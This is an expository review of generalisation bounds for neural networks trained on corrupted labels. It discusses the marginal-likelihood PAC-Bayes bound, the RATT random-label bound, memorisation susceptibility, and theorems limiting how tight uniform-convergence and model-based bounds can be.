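A low bound can explain a low test error because it rules out a high one. The yᵀH⁻¹y bound does this for very wide networks trained on clean labels that follow a simple rule. Once a bound exceeds the error of random guessing, a further increase doesn't change what it guarantees, and the link between its value and test error is only a correlation.

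Almost any measure of training difficulty, including the number of passes needed to fit the labels, rises when the labels become random. Yet Belkin and colleagues' two kernels had very similar test errors despite needing very different numbers of passes. Training difficulty can therefore distinguish true labels from random ones without showing which of two methods has the lower test error.

An experiment that changed only the labels can't show whether large gradients cause high test error or whether wrong labels cause both. To find out, researchers would have to change the size of the gradients while keeping the labels fixed, much as Farhang and colleagues did with margins.

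## Does a labelling's probability under random weights predict test error?

An untrained network with random weights has only a tiny chance of giving every image in a large training set its given label, but that chance is far higher for some labellings than for others. Valle-Pérez and Louis use this probability to derive a bound on test error. In their experiments on two-class image data, the bound rises with label corruption and stays fairly close to the measured error. However, the theorem applies to a network drawn at random from those that fit the data, not to one trained by gradient descent.

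### From one classifier to all that fit

The simplest version of the bound concerns a single classifier h, whose prior probability P(h) we fix before seeing the data. If h has a test error above ε, it classifies all n independent training examples correctly with a probability below (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−εn). If we choose ε so that e^(−εn) = δP(h), the chance that h has a test error above ε and still fits the training set is at most δP(h). The prior probabilities add up to 1, so the chance that this happens for at least one classifier is at most δ. Solving for ε gives the bound from the discussion of label-independent measures. With probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier with no training errors has a test error of at most (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ))/n.

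This version is too weak for neural networks because it treats two networks as different classifiers even if they disagree on only one image. The prior probability is therefore spread over an enormous number of nearly identical classifiers, each with a tiny P(h).

Valle-Pérez and Louis therefore add up the probabilities of all the classifiers that fit the training set S. They call the set of these classifiers C(S). If P is the distribution of classifiers that random weights produce, the total P(C(S)) is the probability that a network with random weights gives every training input its training label. Statisticians call this the marginal likelihood.

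The theorem is about a classifier drawn from the posterior, Q(h) = P(h)/P(C(S)), which keeps only the classifiers in C(S) and leaves their relative probabilities unchanged. In principle, anyone could sample from it by drawing random weights again and again until a network fits every label. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training set, a draw h from the posterior satisfies, with probability at least 1 − γ,

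$$\text{test error of } h < 1-e^{-B}, \qquad B = \frac{\ln\bigl(1/P(C(S))\bigr) + \ln\bigl(n/(\delta\gamma)\bigr)}{n-1}$$

Here δ is the tolerated chance of an unrepresentative training set, and γ is the tolerated chance of an unlucky draw. The bound 1 − e^(−B) is close to B when B is small and never reaches 100 per cent.

In the proof, a classifier is bad if its test error is above ε. Each bad classifier fits the training set with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, so the total prior probability of the bad classifiers that fit, averaged over training sets, is also at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. If P(C(S)) is much larger than that, bad classifiers make up only a small share of those that fit, and a classifier drawn from the posterior is rarely bad. Because the right ε depends on P(C(S)), and therefore on the training set, the argument has to work for every ε at once. This adds ln n to the numerator of B and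 changes the denominator from n to n − 1.

### Likely and unlikely labellings

For n fixed inputs and two classes, the probabilities of the 2ⁿ possible labellings add up to 1, so their average is 2⁻ⁿ. At most one labelling in a thousand can have more than a thousand times this probability, since otherwise the sum would exceed 1. For random labels, ln(1/P(C(S))) is therefore almost always at least n ln 2 − 6.9. The main term of B is then about ln 2 or more, however many examples there are. This corresponds to a test error of about 1 − e^(−ln 2) = 1/2 or more, where 1/2 is the error of random guessing.

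The table gives the bound for 10,000 examples, with δ and γ both at 0.05.

| Probability that random weights give the training labels | ln(1/P(C(S))) | Bound on test error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 7 | 0.2% |
| 10^(−300) | 691 | 6.8% |
| 10^(−1,000) | 2,303 | 20.7% |
| 2^(−10,000), or about 10^(−3,010) | 6,931 | 50.1% |

A labelling can therefore have a low bound on test error even if nobody would ever see a random network produce it, as long as it is far more likely than the average labelling.

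This probability is related to test error because it can be broken into predictions of one training label at a time. P(C(S)) is the probability that a random network gets the first label right, times the probability that a network drawn from those that do also gets the second right, and so on. Its logarithm therefore adds up how well such networks predict each new label from the earlier ones, and the earlier labels don't help when labels are random.

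Valle-Pérez and Louis use this product to compare the bound with the true error. If the average test error of posterior draws falls in proportion to n^(−α), for some α between 0 and 1, then under a further mild condition the bound falls at the same rate. If the error also varies little enough, the bound is 1/(1 − α) times the error for large n, which is twice the error when α is 1/2. This result doesn't apply to corrupted labels, because test error measured against noisy labels can't fall to zero.

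Random label flips limit how low the bound can be. Even a prior that gives the correct labels high probability cannot give extra probability to the particular labels that happened to flip. With a flip rate of η, the labelling's probability is therefore almost always at most about e^(−n h(η)), where h(η) = −η ln η − (1 − η) ln(1 − η) is the binary entropy. For large n, the bound is at least about 1 − e^(−h(η)).

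| Flip rate η | Lowest possible noisy test error | Bound is at least about |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5% | 18% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 28% |
| 0.2 | 20% | 39% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% |

The bound can therefore remain informative at moderate corruption, but it can't be tight. By contrast, the yᵀH⁻¹y bound from the previous section typically exceeds 50 per cent before 2 per cent of the labels are wrong.

### The Gaussian-process approximation

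Nobody can estimate a probability such as 10^(−300) by drawing random networks and counting. Valle-Pérez and Louis instead approximate the network by an infinitely wide one. Its output is a sum of very many small random contributions, so by the central limit theorem the outputs on any set of inputs follow a joint Gaussian distribution. A random function with this property is called a Gaussian process. When the average output is zero, a kernel determines the distribution completely:

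$$K(x,x') = \mathbb{E}_w\left[f_w(x)\,f_w(x')\right]$$

Here f_w(x) is the network's output for input x with random weights w. This kernel compares the outputs of untrained networks, whereas the neural tangent kernel compares their gradients.

The sign of the output decides the class. If the outputs for two similar images have a correlation of 0.9, both are positive with probability 1/4 + arcsin(0.9)/(2π), or about 43 per cent. The probability that the first is positive and the second negative is only 7 per cent. A random network therefore tends to give similar images the same label, so a labelling that gives different labels to many similar images is very unlikely.

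For example, suppose 10,000 images form 5,000 such pairs, with no correlation between pairs. If the labels match within every pair, the bound is about 35 per cent. If the labels are random, about half of the pairs have different labels and the bound is about 58 per cent. The second bound exceeds 50 per cent because a few very likely labellings raise the average probability to 2⁻ⁿ, and a typical random labelling falls below that average.

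For n images, P(C(S)) is the probability that n correlated Gaussian outputs all have the required signs. This probability has no exact formula, so Valle-Pérez and Louis approximate it with expectation propagation, which replaces each sign condition with a Gaussian factor and adjusts the factors in turn until they stop changing. The kernel has an exact formula for fully connected networks. For more complicated networks, they estimate it from randomly initialised networks, using one for every ten training examples.

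### Results with corrupted labels

Valle-Pérez and Louis turned CIFAR-10, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST into two-class problems by combining the first five classes into one class and the last five into another. They took 10,000 training examples from each dataset and corrupted a growing share of the labels. They trained a four-layer convolutional network and a fully connected network with two hidden layers until each network fitted every label.

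For both networks, the bound and the measured test error rose with the corruption level. The bound also ranked the three data sets correctly, with MNIST the easiest and CIFAR-10 the hardest. The bound therefore meets both parts of the data-complexity criterion.

In the 2025 audit, Zhang and Louis repeated the test with a 50-layer residual network on two-class Fashion-MNIST, again with 10,000 examples. The bound rose smoothly with corruption, unlike the path norm. In a separate comparison without corruption, the bound differed between MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 and fell at a different rate for each as the training set grew, much as test error did. Louis co-wrote both papers and they use the same kind of bound on some of the same data sets, so the audit is not independent confirmation. The bound also could not have failed the audit's tests of optimisers and learning rates, because its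 calculation doesn't involve training.

The audit also includes a test that changes the images instead of the labels. Zhang and Louis rearranged the pixels of two-class MNIST digits, either in the same way for every image or independently at random for each one. The ranges below cover two optimisers and two rules for when to stop training.

| Network | Pixels | Test error | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
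| Fully connected | Original | 3.1–3.4% | 14.2% |
| Fully connected | Same rearrangement | 3.2–3.4% | 14.2% |
| Fully connected | Independent rearrangements | 48.8–49.8% | 53.2% |
| 50-layer residual | Original | 1.4–2.5% | 10.1% |
| 50-layer residual | Same rearrangement | 4.1–6.0% | 17.0% |
| 50-layer residual | Independent rearrangements | 43.7–46.0% | 50.4% |

On the original digits, the bound is four to seven times the test error, so it is informative but not tight. It still ranks the two networks correctly. The residual network has both the lower test error and the lower bound on the original digits, while the fully connected network has both when every image is rearranged in the same way.

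With 10,000 examples, a bound of 14.2 per cent corresponds to a P(C(S)) of roughly 10^(−660), and a bound of 53.2 per cent corresponds to about 10^(−3,290). The second probability is below the average for a labelling, as in the example with pairs of images.

### Why functions work better than weights

The PAC-Bayes measures that Zhang and Louis found unreliable compare distributions over weights, whereas the marginal-likelihood bound compares distributions over the functions that those weights compute. Valle-Pérez and Louis prove that the KL divergence between two distributions over functions is never larger than the KL divergence between the corresponding distributions over weights, and it can be much smaller.

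The difference arises because many weight settings compute the same function. For example, the units in a layer of 1,024 hidden units can be ordered in 1,024! ways, and every ordering gives the same function if each unit keeps its connections. A posterior concentrated around one trained network covers only one of these orderings. If the posteriors around different orderings don't overlap, spreading the probability equally over all of them lowers the KL divergence by ln(1,024!), or about 6,078. With 10,000 training examples, that is almost as large as the 6,931 for a typical random labelling. A measure based on a single set of weights can therefore be too high for a reason unrelated to the labels.

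### Limits of the bound

The theorem assumes noiseless data, meaning each input has one fixed label. Random corruption breaks this assumption, but the proof uses it only to ensure that some classifier fits the training set. A classifier with noisy test error ε still fits n independent examples with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. So if some network can fit the corrupted labels, the bound still holds and limits noisy test error.

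A more serious limit is that the guarantee applies to a random draw from the posterior. Deployed networks are trained with SGD or Adam, which may favour some of the classifiers that fit the training data over others. Valle-Pérez and Louis cite experiments by Mingard and colleagues (2020), in which SGD found functions with probabilities close to those in the posterior. This is evidence, though not proof, that the bound applies to trained networks.

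The theorem allows training to differ considerably from the posterior. Suppose training never makes any set of classifiers more than r times as likely as the posterior does. The chance of an unlucky network then rises from γ to at most rγ. Dividing γ by r cancels this increase and adds ln r to the numerator of B. Even for r = 10^100, ln r is only about 230, which raises the bound on error by about two percentage points with 10,000 examples. However, nobody has established such a limit for ordinary training.

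Training plays no part in calculating the bound, so the bound has the same value for every optimiser and learning rate and can't explain why one training method has a lower test error than another. The Gaussian-process approximation also ignores the network's width and its ability to learn new features, which can matter a lot for some data sets. Zhang and Louis accept these objections and describe the bound as a tool for calibrating other measures. If the bound stopped predicting test error because of feature learning or heavy data augmentation, they would take that as evidence that measures of the trained network are needed.

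The published values are also only estimates of the bound. Expectation propagation has no guaranteed accuracy in this setting, and Valle-Pérez and Louis suspect that it causes systematic errors in how fast the bound falls with more data. There is also no guarantee on the error from replacing a finite network with an infinitely wide one. Computing time grows with the cube of the number of examples, which limits the method to about 100,000 examples. The theorem and experiments cover two classes, and the probability would be harder to compute with more.

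### Is a high prior probability a kind of simplicity?

Valle-Pérez and Louis link the bound's success to a bias of neural networks towards simple functions. Random weights produce simple functions more often, so a network trained on data with a simple rule should do well on new examples. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that such explanations are incomplete. Classical theorems show that a simple model class, one that can produce few labellings, has a small generalisation gap. The newer explanations instead call a single classifier simple because it is smooth, has a small norm or has a short description. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem linking any of these properties to low test error.

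They add that the simplicity of a single classifier depends on how one describes it, since a rule with a short description in one code can have a long one in another. The classical guarantee avoids this problem because it depends only on the class, and it is the same for a thousand extremely complicated classifiers as for a thousand simple ones.

The bound for one classifier with a prior fixed in advance gives a guarantee that depends on that classifier's own prior probability, but the proof does not require a classifier with a high prior probability to be simple. For example, someone could draw a random label for every possible image and give the resulting classifier a prior probability of one half. If it then fitted 10,000 training examples, the bound on its test error would be 0.04 per cent, even though no short rule describes the classifier.

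The guarantee holds because few classifiers can have a high prior probability. For instance, at most a thousand can have a probability of 1/1,000 or more, so the bound still relies on a small class. Sterkenburg and colleagues make a similar point about PAC-Bayes bounds based on compression. These bounds are tight only if the classifiers that fit the data are compressible under the chosen prior, which is an assumption about the learning problem.

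This objection is right about simplicity, but it is weaker against the marginal-likelihood bound as an account of label corruption. The bound holds even if the labels don't suit the network, although it is then high. One can estimate P(C(S)) from the architecture and the training set, so there is no need to assume that the labels suit the network. A high probability for the true labels is therefore a reason to expect low test error from posterior draws, and random labels almost never have a high probability.

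The theorem does not explain why the correct labels of real images should be likely under random weights. Sterkenburg and colleagues discuss several possible reasons. The world may be simple, or people may collect and organise data in ways that create simple patterns. Whether the correct labels are likely may also depend on the kind of task.

The experiment with rearranged pixels supports the idea that the match between data and architecture matters. Rearranging every image in the same way loses no information, because the rearrangement can be undone. The bound doesn't change for the fully connected network, which treats all pixel positions alike. But the estimated probability of the same labels falls from about 10^(−460) to 10^(−800) for the residual network, whose filters detect patterns among neighbouring pixels, and its test error more than doubles on average.

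## Can deliberately mislabelled data certify a trained network?

A network that fits its real training labels but not random ones mixed in with them probably has a low test error. In *RATT*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2021) turn this idea into a bound on test error. They give m unlabelled inputs random labels, add them to the n labelled training examples, and train as usual. The bound compares the network's training error on the real labels with its training error on the random ones. Unlike the marginal-likelihood bound, it uses the trained network itself, so its value can vary with the optimiser and the stopping time.

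### The two-class inequality

Let e_real be the training error on the real labels and e_rand the training error on the random ones. With two classes, about half of the random labels are correct by chance. The training algorithm has no way to distinguish these examples from the real ones, so the network's error on them should be about e_real. Let e_wrong be the network's error on the other half, measured against the given labels. Then e_rand is about (e_real + e_wrong)/2, so e_wrong is about 2e_rand − e_real.

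A network that disagrees with a wrong label has the right answer, since there are only two classes. On the mislabelled inputs, it therefore gives the wrong answer for a share 1 − e_wrong, or e_real + 1 − 2e_rand. Training pushed the network towards the wrong answer on exactly these inputs, so it should not do worse on new ones. With sampling errors included, the bound in *RATT* is

$$\text{test error} \le e_{\text{real}} + 1 - 2e_{\text{rand}} + \left(\sqrt2\,e_{\text{rand}} + 2 + \frac{m}{2n}\right)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\delta)}{m}}$$

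with probability at least 1 − δ. The last term allows for an uneven split between correct and wrong random labels, for a different error on the labels that are correct by chance, and for an unrepresentative set of mislabelled inputs.

Suppose the network has an error of 0.02 on the real labels and 0.48 on 1,000 random ones. About 500 of the random labels are correct, and the network disagrees with 10 of them. Its other 470 disagreements are with the 500 wrong labels, so it reproduces only 30 of those. That is 6 per cent, which equals 0.02 + 1 − 2 × 0.48 and can be calculated without knowing which labels were wrong.

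The table adds the sampling term for 50,000 real labels, 10,000 random ones and δ = 0.05.

| Error on real labels | Error on random labels | Main terms | Full bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.04 |

In the last row, the network has fitted every random label, so the bound is vacuous. A useful bound requires stopping training before the network has fitted most of the wrong labels, which is possible because networks usually fit correct labels first.

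The bound also responds correctly to label corruption. If the real labels were random too, both parts of the training set would be the same kind of data, so the network's error would be about equal on each. The main terms would then add up to about 1 − e_rand, which is at least one half unless the network does worse than guessing on its training set.

### What the proof covers

The one doubtful step is the claim that the network does no worse on new inputs than on mislabelled training inputs. Garg and colleagues prove it for 0–1 error minimisation, which means choosing the classifier that makes the fewest training mistakes of any in the model class.

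Keep the correctly labelled examples fixed, including those that are correct by chance. For a classifier f, let C(f) be its number of mistakes on them and W(f) the number of wrong training labels it disagrees with. Let W̄(f) be the expected number of disagreements on a fresh set of mislabelled inputs of the same size. The chosen classifier f̂ minimises C + W. Let f* be the classifier that minimises C + W̄. Then

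$$C(\hat f)+W(\hat f)\le C(f^*)+W(f^*), \qquad C(f^*)+\bar W(f^*)\le C(\hat f)+\bar W(\hat f)$$

Adding the two inequalities cancels C and leaves

$$W(\hat f)-\bar W(\hat f)\le W(f^*)-\bar W(f^*)$$

The classifier f* does not depend on which mislabelled inputs were drawn, so Hoeffding's inequality shows that the right side is small compared with the number of mislabelled inputs. The chosen classifier therefore disagrees with wrong training labels at most slightly more often than with fresh wrong labels. The argument needs no complexity measure for the model class.

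This theorem has little practical value for large networks, though. If the model class contains networks that fit every training label, including the wrong ones, minimising the 0–1 error will produce one of them, and the bound will be vacuous. The bound could be low for a network stopped early, but the theorem does not apply to such a network because it has not minimised the 0–1 error.

Garg and colleagues also prove a version for linear models trained by gradient descent, with or without early stopping. The result requires that the trained classifier depend little, on average, on any single example. With squared error and a small step size, a wrong label can't help the classifier predict the correct one. The predictions on the training inputs after k steps are (I − (I − τH)ᵏ)y, where H now contains the inner products of the inputs. The diagonal entries of this matrix are never negative,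 so changing an input's label from +1 to −1 can't raise the prediction there.

### The assumption for deep networks

For deep networks, Garg and colleagues have to assume what they prove in the other two cases, which is that the network disagrees with the wrong labels in its training set no more often than with new wrong labels, apart from a sampling error of order 1/√m. Min, Ge and Tai (2022), in *Why the pseudo label based semi-supervised learning algorithm is effective?*, say that this holds in almost all scenarios because networks tend to overfit their training data. That is a good reason to expect it, but checking it requires the true labels of the inputs that received random ones, so someone who has only unlabelled inputs can't do so.

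*For self-supervised learning, Rationality implies generalization, provably* (2020) describes how the assumption could fail. It splits the gap between training and test accuracy into three parts, using a second training run in which a small share of the labels is wrong. It measures all accuracies in the split against the true labels.

- The robustness gap is the training accuracy lost by adding the wrong labels.
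- The memorisation gap is the difference, in the noisy run, between accuracy on all training examples and accuracy on the mislabelled ones.
- The rationality gap is accuracy on the mislabelled training examples minus test accuracy.

If the four accuracies are 99, 98, 95 and 94 per cent, the gaps are 1, 3 and 1 points, which add up to the 5-point difference between the first and last accuracies. A positive rationality gap means that training on a picture of a cat labelled "dog" makes the network more likely to answer "cat" than not training on the picture. RATT's assumption rules out such a gap, apart from sampling error.

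The paper calls the gap "rationality" because a positive gap would waste accuracy that one could recover simply by adding each test image to the training set with a random label. This makes a large positive gap implausible for a sensible training method, but doesn't rule out a small one. A gap of two points would make the two-class bound two points too low.

### More than two classes

With K classes, a network that makes a mistake on a new input matches a randomly chosen wrong label only once in K − 1 times, so each match has to count as K − 1 mistakes. The same steps as before then give the multiclass bound, which Min and colleagues restate as

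$$\text{test error} \le e_{\text{real}} + (K-1)\left(1-\frac{K}{K-1}\,e_{\text{rand}}\right) + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\delta)}{2m}}$$

where c is at most 2K + √K + m/(n√K).

The middle term is zero when the network does no better than chance on the random labels, and each percentage point of accuracy above chance adds K points to the bound. Suppose a ten-class network has an error of 2 per cent on the real labels and reproduces 3 per cent of the random labels that are wrong. Its error on the random labels is then 87.5 per cent, and the main terms add up to 27 per cent. If the network reproduces those wrong labels because it memorised them, its test error could be far below 27 per cent.

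The sampling term also grows with K. For the sample sizes in the table above, it is about 34 percentage points with 10 classes and over 300 with 100.

### Results on images and text

Garg and colleagues tested the method in 2021 on standard image and language tasks. For language, they fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to tell positive from negative film reviews in the IMDb data set. The bound on the error was 20.2 per cent, much closer to the measured error of 11.96 per cent than most of the bounds in earlier sections were to theirs.

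Garg and colleagues report that their predictions closely followed actual performance on images, but the table of multiclass results in *RATT* leaves out a sampling term of 30.7 percentage points. A predicted accuracy of 90 per cent in that table would therefore guarantee only 59.3 per cent. That is far better than guessing among ten classes, but too low to be of much use for a good classifier. On CIFAR-100 the bound was vacuous.

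A high bound is not evidence of high test error either. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Track Memorization* (Forouzesh, Sedghi and Thiran, 2022) reports experiments with 10 per cent label noise in which some models memorised every wrong label and still had high test accuracy. RATT could certify such models only earlier in training, if at all.

### Comparison with a held-out test set

The usual way to certify a classifier is to keep some labelled examples out of training and count its mistakes on them. *Sample Compression Unleashed* (2024) calls Langford's binomial test-set bound the tightest for error rates when independent sampling is the only assumption. This bound is the largest test error at which the probability of making at most the observed number of mistakes is still at least δ. With 20 mistakes on 1,000 held-out examples and δ = 0.05, it is about 2.9 per cent. The first row of the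 table above has the same 2 per cent error on real labels, but its bound is 12 per cent, even with 10,000 random labels. The held-out bound also needs no assumption about how the network was trained.

Garg and colleagues want an alternative to held-out data because holding out examples shrinks the training set, and because the guarantee gets weaker each time someone reuses the held-out set. RATT keeps all the labelled examples for training and needs only extra unlabelled inputs, which are often cheap to collect.

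These advantages are smaller than they seem. When labels are scarce, the m/(2n) in RATT's sampling term becomes large. With 1,000 real labels and an e_rand of 0.48, the sampling term is at least about 15 percentage points for any m. If the network made four mistakes on 200 of those labels held out for testing, the bound would be about 4.5 per cent. The network would then have only 800 labels to learn from, but with RATT it would have to learn from all 1,000 real labels mixed with thousands of random ones.

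Reuse also weakens RATT's guarantee. Someone who computes the bound after each of 100 epochs and picks the lowest value needs it to hold for all 100 networks. Dividing δ by 100 achieves this, but raises the sampling term in the first row of the table from about 6 points to about 8. The bound also applies only to the network trained with the random labels, so it wouldn't cover a network retrained without them, which would probably be better.

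### Training sets that already contain wrong labels

RATT can measure how well a network fits random labels because the person using it adds those labels and knows which examples have them. Forouzesh and colleagues point out that when a training set contains unknown labelling mistakes, measuring the fit to its correct and wrong labels separately would require the true labels. Adding random labels to such a set would still give a bound, but on the error measured against noisy test labels.

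Their alternative trains only temporary copies of the network on random labels. After each epoch, they copy the network, train the copy for a single step on a small batch of randomly labelled inputs, record how much the loss on that batch falls, and discard the copy. The network's susceptibility is the average fall over the epochs so far. A network that has learned a rule should fit the random labels slowly, while one that has been memorising should fit them quickly. In one example, a network trained on clean CIFAR-10 labels took 99 steps to fit the label "cat" to an image of a deer, while a network trained with 50 per cent label noise took two.

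Across many networks trained on CIFAR-10 with 50 per cent label noise, susceptibility correlated at 0.884 with the share of wrong training labels that the network had fitted. Forouzesh and colleagues then selected the networks with above-average training accuracy and below-average susceptibility. The table compares the average test accuracy of the selected networks with that of networks that were above average on both measures.

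| Data set | Low susceptibility | High susceptibility |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 50% noise | 76.2% | 70.6% |
| CIFAR-10N (human mistakes) | 87.2% | 85.4% |
| Animal-10N (images from web searches) | 96.4% | 92.5% |
| Clothing-1M (labels from accompanying text) | 61.8% | 57.9% |

On the first data set, selecting networks with the help of the true labels gave an accuracy of 77.9 per cent, only slightly more than selecting without them. To predict test accuracy as well as susceptibility did, a validation set with noisy labels had to be about ten times larger than the small one tried first. Susceptibility is therefore a practical way to choose between networks, but it gives no bound on any network's error.

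### Later uses of the idea

Min and colleagues apply RATT's bound to pseudo-labelling, in which a first model labels a large unlabelled set and a second model trains on those labels. They assume that if a small enough share of the labels is random, the second model has error at most ε on correct labels and fits the random ones hardly better than chance. The main terms of the bound are then at most (1 + b)ε for a constant b, and the sampling term shrinks like 1/√N, where N is the number of unlabelled inputs. If the first model is accurate enough, one round of pseudo-labelling eventually gives the same bound as having the true labels for all N inputs.

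The weak point is that the first model's mistakes are not random, so the second model can learn them as a rule, as networks do with human labelling mistakes. Min and colleagues add some random labels so that they can apply the theorem, but the first model's mistakes are still systematic.

*Learned Random Label Predictions as a Neural Network Complexity Metric* (2024) also trains a network on true and random labels at once, but gives it separate outputs for the random labels, like the heads that estimate Rademacher complexity. Training can include a penalty for fitting the random labels. RATT's inequality doesn't apply to this design, because the network can memorise an example's random label and still predict its class correctly.

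Garg later co-wrote *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (2023), which drops the requirement that new inputs come from the training distribution. The method trains a second network, called a critic, to agree with the original network on the old data and disagree with it on unlabelled inputs from the new distribution. If the original network errs on 5 per cent of the old data, and the critic disagrees with it on 2 per cent of the old inputs and 12 per cent of the new ones, the bound on the new error is 5 + (12 − 2) = 15 per cent, plus a sampling term.

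This bound also assumes that the true labels do not increase the disagreement by more than the critic does. The argument for this is that the critic is trained to make the network fail, whereas nobody chose the true labels for that purpose. But training may not find the worst critic, and the bound is then too low if the true labels differ from the network's predictions by more than the critic does.

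## How tight can any bound be when a network fits noisy labels?

A complexity measure must depend on the labels to explain the effect of corruption, but this dependence doesn't guarantee a useful bound. Belkin argues that for a classifier that fits noisy labels, a valid and useful bound must fall in the very narrow range between the noise level and the error of random guessing. Several theorems also limit how tight bounds can be, but each theorem's assumptions exclude some kinds of bound.

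### Between the noise level and guessing

For a two-class classifier that fits every training label, the generalisation gap is at least the flip rate η. A complexity term below η would make the bound false, and one above one half would make it vacuous. A useful bound therefore needs

$$\eta \le \text{complexity term} \le \tfrac12$$

| Corruption level p | Lowest possible noisy test error η | Largest useful bound | Ratio of the two |
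|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 10 |
| 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.5 | 1.11 |

A bound that is always twice the true error can be useful when η is 0.05, but not when η is 0.4, because a useful bound must then fall between 0.4 and 0.5. The ratio of the upper limit to the lower is 1/p for any number of classes. With ten classes and p = 0.8, the limits are 0.90 and 0.72, a ratio of 1.25. Typical bounds contain constants and logarithmic factors much larger than this, and in 2021 Belkin knew of no general bound that was tight enough.

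The kernel experiments of Belkin and colleagues make this a practical problem, because their classifiers stayed close to the Bayes error, the lowest possible error, at p = 0.8. Zhang and colleagues' results with true labels did not require such a tight bound, since a data-dependent bound can be fairly loose and still useful if the Bayes error is small. Belkin finds it hard to see how an ordinary capacity term, such as one based on norms, could track the noise level this closely, unless it involves a procedure such as cross-validation, which tests a classifier on examples left out of training.

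This is a plausibility argument, not a proof. The marginal-likelihood bound shows that a label-dependent term can in principle fall in the required range. At η = 0.4, the bound's lowest typical value for large n is 1 − e^(−h(0.4)), or about 49 per cent. With 10,000 examples, the random flips alone contribute about 6,730 to ln(1/P(C(S))), and the bound reaches 50 per cent at about 6,915. That leaves only 185 for everything else about the labels, whereas the total for correctly labelled MNIST digits was about 1,500. The bound for a real network at this noise level would therefore probably be above 50 per cent.

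### The reversed data set

Many of the bounds in earlier sections rely on uniform convergence, which bounds the difference between training and test error for every classifier in a class at once. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, prove that this method can fail even with the smallest class that makes sense. They exclude a set of training sets with total probability δ and keep only the classifiers that the algorithm returns on the rest. The bound is then the largest difference between the test error of any of these classifiers and the same classifier's error on any of the remaining training sets.

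In their example, each input has two parts. The first part is 2yu, where y is the label (+1 or −1) and u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n. The second part, z, consists of D Gaussian numbers with variance 32/D, independent of each other and of the label. A linear classifier starts with zero weights and takes one gradient step for each of the n training examples. Its weights become 2nu for the first part and the sum of the yᵢzᵢ for the second.

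The table shows how much each part adds to the score for the correct label when D = 1,024n.

| Input | First part | Second part | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| New example | 4 | 0, give or take 1 | Almost always right |
| Training example | 4 | About 32 | Right |
| Training example with z replaced by −z | 4 | About −32 | Wrong |

The second part is large on training examples, because the weights contain a copy of each zᵢ, and small on new ones. The classifier gets only about 3 in 100,000 new examples wrong, but it gets every example wrong in a copy of the training set with the sign of each z flipped.

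A Gaussian vector is as likely as its negative, so the reversed set is as likely as the original. Setting aside a quarter of all training sets therefore leaves at least one such pair intact, and for that pair the classifier has a tiny test error but misclassifies every point in the reversed set. In general, if D is large enough relative to n, the gap is at most ε but the tightest uniform bound is at least 1 − ε.

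Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a trained network. They trained a ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units to distinguish two classes, which were spheres in 1,000 dimensions with radii 1 and 1.1. Its test error fell roughly like 1/√n, where n is the number of training points. They then moved every training point to the other sphere and changed its label to match. The trained network misclassified all of the moved points, even when n was about 60,000.

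They also found that existing bounds can get worse with more data. In a five-layer network trained on MNIST one example at a time, ten times as much data reduced test error by a factor of about 2.7 but raised the margin bounds of Bartlett and colleagues and of Neyshabur and colleagues by a factor of at least 4.8, because the weight norms grew. The bounds scaled better with the amount of data when the batches were larger.

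Belkin cites the theorem as strict proof that good performance is incompatible with uniform bounds in certain settings. But all the labels in the example are correct, so the theorem shows a weakness in a method of proof, not an effect of label noise. It also does not rule out uniform convergence for networks trained with explicit regularisation.

Bartlett and Long also object that the method fails here because a classifier with low test error does badly on one data set. To guarantee low test error, a bound only has to rule out classifiers that do well in training and badly on test data. A one-sided bound, which limits only how far test error can exceed training error, would be enough. In the example, the one-sided bound is at most ε, but only because every classifier in the class has a test error of at most ε. Nagarajan and Kolter accept that their theorem doesn't cover one-sided bounds.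 They reply that existing techniques are two-sided and hard to convert, and that even PAC-Bayes bounds, which usually appear in one-sided form, are nearly vacuous in their examples.

### Bounds computed from the trained model alone

Bartlett and Long's own theorem does involve noisy labels, in linear regression with more input features than examples. It is about the least-norm interpolant, the linear function with the shortest weight vector among those that fit the data exactly. The interpolant's excess error is its squared test error minus the lowest possible value.

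Suppose a bound on the excess error depends only on the learned function, the number of examples n and δ. Suppose also that it holds for a broad class of distributions and grows by at most a fixed factor when n doubles. Then, for some quite ordinary Gaussian distributions, the true excess error is at most of order 1/√n with high probability, but for most n the bound exceeds a fixed constant at least half the time.

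The proof compares two sources of data that lead to the same learned functions. The first draws inputs from a Gaussian distribution with about n² dimensions, so no input occurs twice. The second uses a fixed set of 2n inputs, drawn in advance from that distribution, and each example reuses one of them with new noise in the label.

After about 1.39n draws from the second source, about half of the 2n inputs have appeared, and about 35 per cent have appeared exactly once. On the inputs that appeared once, the interpolant repeats their single noisy label. If the noise has variance σ², the interpolant's average squared error on a new label for these inputs is 2σ², while the best possible value is σ². The excess error over all inputs is therefore at least about 0.35σ², however large n is.

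The least-norm interpolant depends only on the distinct inputs and the average label of each. After we average the labels of repeated inputs, a training set from the second source looks like one from the first, if the labels have the same mixture of averages. We therefore can't tell from the learned function which source produced the data. A bound that is high enough for the second source must also be high for the first, where the true excess error is small.

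This result rules out many bounds that depend on the labels through the trained model. It does not cover bounds that also use the training set, because repeated inputs in that set could be used to distinguish the two sources.

### Low-norm interpolators

Under stronger assumptions, uniform convergence can give the correct error for noisy data. *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* (Koehler, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) applies it only to functions that have small weights and fit the training set exactly. This removes the problem of the reversed data set, because a function that gets that set wrong doesn't fit it and is therefore excluded.

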